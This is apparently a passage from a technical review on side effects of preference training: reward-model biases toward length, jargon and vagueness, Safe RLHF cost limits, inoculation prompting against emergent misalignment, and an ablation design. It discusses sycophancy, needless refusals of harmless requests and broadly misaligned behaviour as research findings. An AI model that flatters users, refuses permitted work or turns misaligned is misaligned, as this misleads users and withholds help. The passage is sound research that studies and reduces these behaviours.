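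The researchers measure skew, the share of pairs in which the reward model prefers the version with the feature, and miscalibration, the share in which its choice differs from the human majority's. The reward models preferred the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, which is close to no preference. That was still an error by the human standard, because people preferred that version only 20.9% of the time.

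Some of the bias could have come from the training data. When only one answer in a pair used a list, labellers had picked it 65.5% of the time, and for jargon they had done so 54.4% of the time. To counter this, Bharadwaj and colleagues found pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as a list, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and kept the original label. They fine-tuned the reward models on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature, in some cases with a few hundred ordinary Arena examples.

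| Feature | Change in skew (points) | 95% interval | Change in miscalibration (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −43.2 to −16.5 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −39.1 to −12.5 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −29.7 to −0.7 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Lists | −10.0 | −20.2 to 0.2 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | −22.8 to 6.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |

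The treatment clearly reduced the reward models' preference for vagueness and jargon, and brought them closer to people's judgements. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed. Treating length, jargon and vagueness together lowered RewardBench scores by about 0.9% and reduced the preference for longer answers from 60.1% to 45.2%, still above the human figure of 33.7%.

The gap between the reward models' preferences and people's may have widened for lists and sycophancy. The models' preference for lists already roughly matched people's, and their preference for flattery was already weaker, so reducing these preferences further overcorrected. This is a fault only if people's preferences are the right standard. They may not be for sycophancy, since one explanation for it is that people like agreement too much.

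The treatment might also have taught the reward models to penalise GPT-4o's style of rewriting, because GPT-4o rewrote only the rejected answers. These tests would miss such a penalty because both versions in each test pair were rewrites. One control would be to train reward models on rejected answers that GPT-4o had paraphrased without adding the feature.

Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train policies with the corrected reward models. In the formatting experiments by Zhang and colleagues, DPO made lists and bold text more common even when the reward model's training data contained neither. Correcting a reward model's data may therefore not fully correct the policy.

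### Separate rewards for helpfulness and safety

A single preference label has to settle any conflict between helpfulness and safety. *Helpful or Safe?* makes this point about the binarised version of UltraFeedback, which reduces four scores to one verdict. Safe RLHF, a method from 2023, keeps the two properties apart. It trains a reward model r on helpfulness labels and a cost model c on harmlessness labels. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives its objective as

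maximise: average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀), subject to: average of c(x, y) ≤ τ

where τ is the highest average cost the developer will accept. As *BSO* (2026) explains, PPO handles the limit through an adaptive multiplier. In effect, the policy maximises r − λc, and the weight λ rises while the average cost is above τ and falls when it is below. The developer sets a limit on harm instead of guessing in advance how many points of helpfulness a harmful answer should lose.

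Safe RLHF needs data with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. PKU-SafeRLHF (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025) is one such dataset, with 265,000 question-answer pairs covering 19 categories of harm. Using this kind of data changes the labels, the reward and the training objective together. If a Safe RLHF model is safer than an ordinary RLHF model, the comparison alone can't show which change was responsible.

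Later methods simplified the procedure. SACPO trains for helpfulness first and then for safety. *SafeDPO* (2025) does both in a single stage, with small changes to DPO and no separate reward or cost model.

A model can stay within a limit on average harm and still be consistently unsafe in one category. Suppose all 19 harm categories are equally common, and a model is always unsafe in one and never in the others. Its average rate of unsafe answers is 5.3%, which would satisfy a limit of 10%. In *Cat-DPO*, Yang, Nian and colleagues (2026) argue that methods with one safety measure for all preference pairs produce models that look safe on average but remain relatively unsafe in a minority of categories.

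Cat-DPO adapts a separate safety margin for each harm category. The margin is the extra amount by which the safe answer must outscore the unsafe one. To show that separate margins cause an improvement, researchers would have to compare Cat-DPO with a version that uses one shared adaptive margin on the same pairs. Neither version would directly protect a property outside the harm categories, such as calibration.

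Stronger safety training often creates a new side effect, the refusal of harmless requests. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) addresses this with different rewards for harmful and harmless prompts. The reward for harmful prompts gives priority to safety. For harmless prompts, the reward is the minimum of the safety, utility and honesty scores, so a high safety score can't make up for low utility. For example, a needless refusal with scores of 1, 0.1 and 1 gets a reward of 0.1, whereas averaging the scores would give it 0.7. OpenAI's safe-completion training multiplies helpfulness by safety, which works in much the same way.

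### Rewards corrected for length or confidence

The simplest correction for length subtracts a fixed number of points per word. A single penalty is unlikely to suit every task because, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out, the ideal length depends on the prompt. A summary should be more concise than a piece of creative writing.

Suppose a reward model overvalues 100 extra words by 0.4 points in summaries but not in stories, and the two tasks are equally common. Subtracting the average error of 0.2 leaves a bias of 0.2 towards long summaries and creates an equal bias against long stories. The average error is now zero, so an audit of the average would miss both biases. At β = 0.1, each bias changes the odds of an answer 100 words longer by a factor of about 7. Rather than subtracting an average, ODIN, which Bharadwaj and colleagues cite, tries to separate features such as length from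 the rest of the reward.

Work on overconfidence gives better evidence of how correcting a reward model affects the policy trained on it. When Leng and colleagues corrected their reward model's bias toward high stated confidence, PPO no longer made the policy more overconfident. Most of the policy's calibration error remained, because it was already there before PPO.

### The KL penalty and mixed data

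Raising the KL penalty usually weakens side effects, but it also weakens the intended effect and doesn't show what caused them. In the four-group example with a 0.3-point bonus for agreement, raising β from 0.1 to 1 makes agreement much rarer and lowers the share of helpful answers from almost 100% to 74%. OpenAI had the same problem when it raised the penalty for InstructGPT.

*Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* applies the penalty for moving away from the starting model only to harmless prompts, so the policy can change freely where its behaviour is unsafe. The penalty limits new refusals of harmless requests, but it also preserves any fault the starting model had on those prompts.

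Developers can also mix in data that helps preserve a property that training might damage, as OpenAI did with pretraining text for InstructGPT. The added data can fix the problem only partly, as with character training for helpful-only models, or cause another side effect, like the extra refusals that Jagadeesh and colleagues saw. Even when it works, developers learn little about which of the original data caused the problem.

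### Inoculation prompting

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, keep the training answers unchanged but add a system prompt that asks for the unwanted trait, then remove the prompt after training. They argue that the prompt makes the trait less surprising, so the model can learn to produce the training answers with less change to its general behaviour.

One test used supervised fine-tuning to train GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics problems, written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary training taught the model both habits. When "You always speak in Spanish" was added to the training prompts, the model later answered other questions in English and still often used capitals. It capitalised less reliably than after ordinary training, though this did not happen with Qwen2.5-7B.

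The method also reduces emergent misalignment. The researchers tested it on three datasets that cause the problem, including insecure code and answers that express unpopular tastes in art and music. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced misalignment from all three. The models still learned the narrow habit in each dataset, and they did not become significantly worse at following instructions.

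Placebo prompts support the explanation. A prompt that described the model as writing code, but didn't mention errors, had no protective effect, while a similar prompt that mentioned subtle errors worked. The effect therefore depended on the prompt's meaning, not just on the presence of extra text.

The protection is incomplete. A system prompt as mild as "You write insecure code" could still bring out broad misalignment in the treated models, although the prompt had not appeared in training and contained no instruction to be broadly misaligned. A developer who tested only with the usual system prompt would miss this misalignment.

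All of these experiments used SFT, and the explanation may not carry over to preference pairs. Consider a prompt with two possible answers, one of which has the trait, and let p be the probability of that answer. SFT on that answer pushes up the trait's log-odds in proportion to 1 − p, so a system prompt that raises p from 1% to 95% cuts the push from 0.99 to 0.05. DPO compares the policy with its starting model under the same system prompt, so its initial push is β/2 whatever the value of p. In this simple case, inoculation would not weaken DPO's push. A real model might still learn to show the trait only when the system prompt is present, so inoculation needs a separate test on preference data.

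### A design for testing a new dataset

Before trying to repair a side effect, a developer should find out how much of it comes from the labels. Three versions of the training, or arms, can show this. All of them begin with the same model and the same SFT on chosen answers. One arm stops there. Another continues with preference training on randomly shuffled labels. The third continues in the same way with the real labels. The total change then divides into

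imitation = SFT alone − starting model

drift = shuffled labels − SFT alone

label effect = real labels − shuffled labels

The three parts always add up to the difference between the real-label arm and the starting model. The following numbers are invented:

| Test | Starting model | SFT alone | Shuffled labels | Real labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with a user's false claim | 30% | 42% | 45% | 53% |
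| Reveals a private detail | 20% | 21% | 27% | 28% |
| Refuses a safe request | 5% | 12% | 10% | 4% |

| Test | Total change (points) | Imitation | Drift | Label effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with a user's false claim | +23 | +12 | +3 | +8 |
| Reveals a private detail | +8 | +1 | +6 | +1 |
| Refuses a safe request | −1 | +7 | −2 | −6 |

Better labels could remove at most about a third of the increase in false claims if they only cancelled the label effect. The developer would gain more by changing the SFT answers. Privacy leaks rise almost entirely during preference training, but nearly all of the rise also occurs with shuffled labels, so a developer who only compared training stages would wrongly attribute it to the labels. A before-and-after test would show almost no change in refusals, because imitation and the labels have large effects in opposite directions.

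Small differences may be due to chance, so each arm needs several training runs with different seeds. A seed fixes the random choices in a run, such as the order of the data. Suppose each arm has five seeds and scores have a standard deviation of 2 points between seeds. The standard error of a difference between two trained arms is √(2²/5 + 2²/5), or about 1.3 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly ±3 points. The label effects on false claims and refusals are then clear, the drift on false claims is borderline, and the label effect on privacy could be zero.

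The developer should also choose all the tests before looking at any results. If training left 20 properties unchanged and each is tested at a 5% significance threshold, on average one of them will seem to have changed. The tests should include one for the target property, helpfulness, because labels that don't improve it are a failure whatever their side effects.

Shuffled labels measure drift imperfectly because the updates they produce partly cancel, so the policy may move less than it does with real labels. If drift grows with distance from the starting point, the shuffled arm will underestimate it and make the label effect look too large. Comparing the two arms at the same KL distance from the SFT model would reduce this problem, as would adding an arm with consistent labels for something irrelevant, such as which answer contains more commas.

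The division also depends on the training method. With PPO, a reward model trained on shuffled labels still inherits values from its base model, so those values count as drift. Labels also determine which answers the model imitates, and SFT on a random answer from each pair would show how much that selection matters.

If a label effect remains, the developer can test a diagnosis with two more arms, one that removes the suspect pairs and one that removes the same number of random pairs. An audit, a method like SAFER, or influence functions could identify the suspect pairs. The developer should train a policy in each arm and repeat the full list of tests, because a repair can have side effects too.
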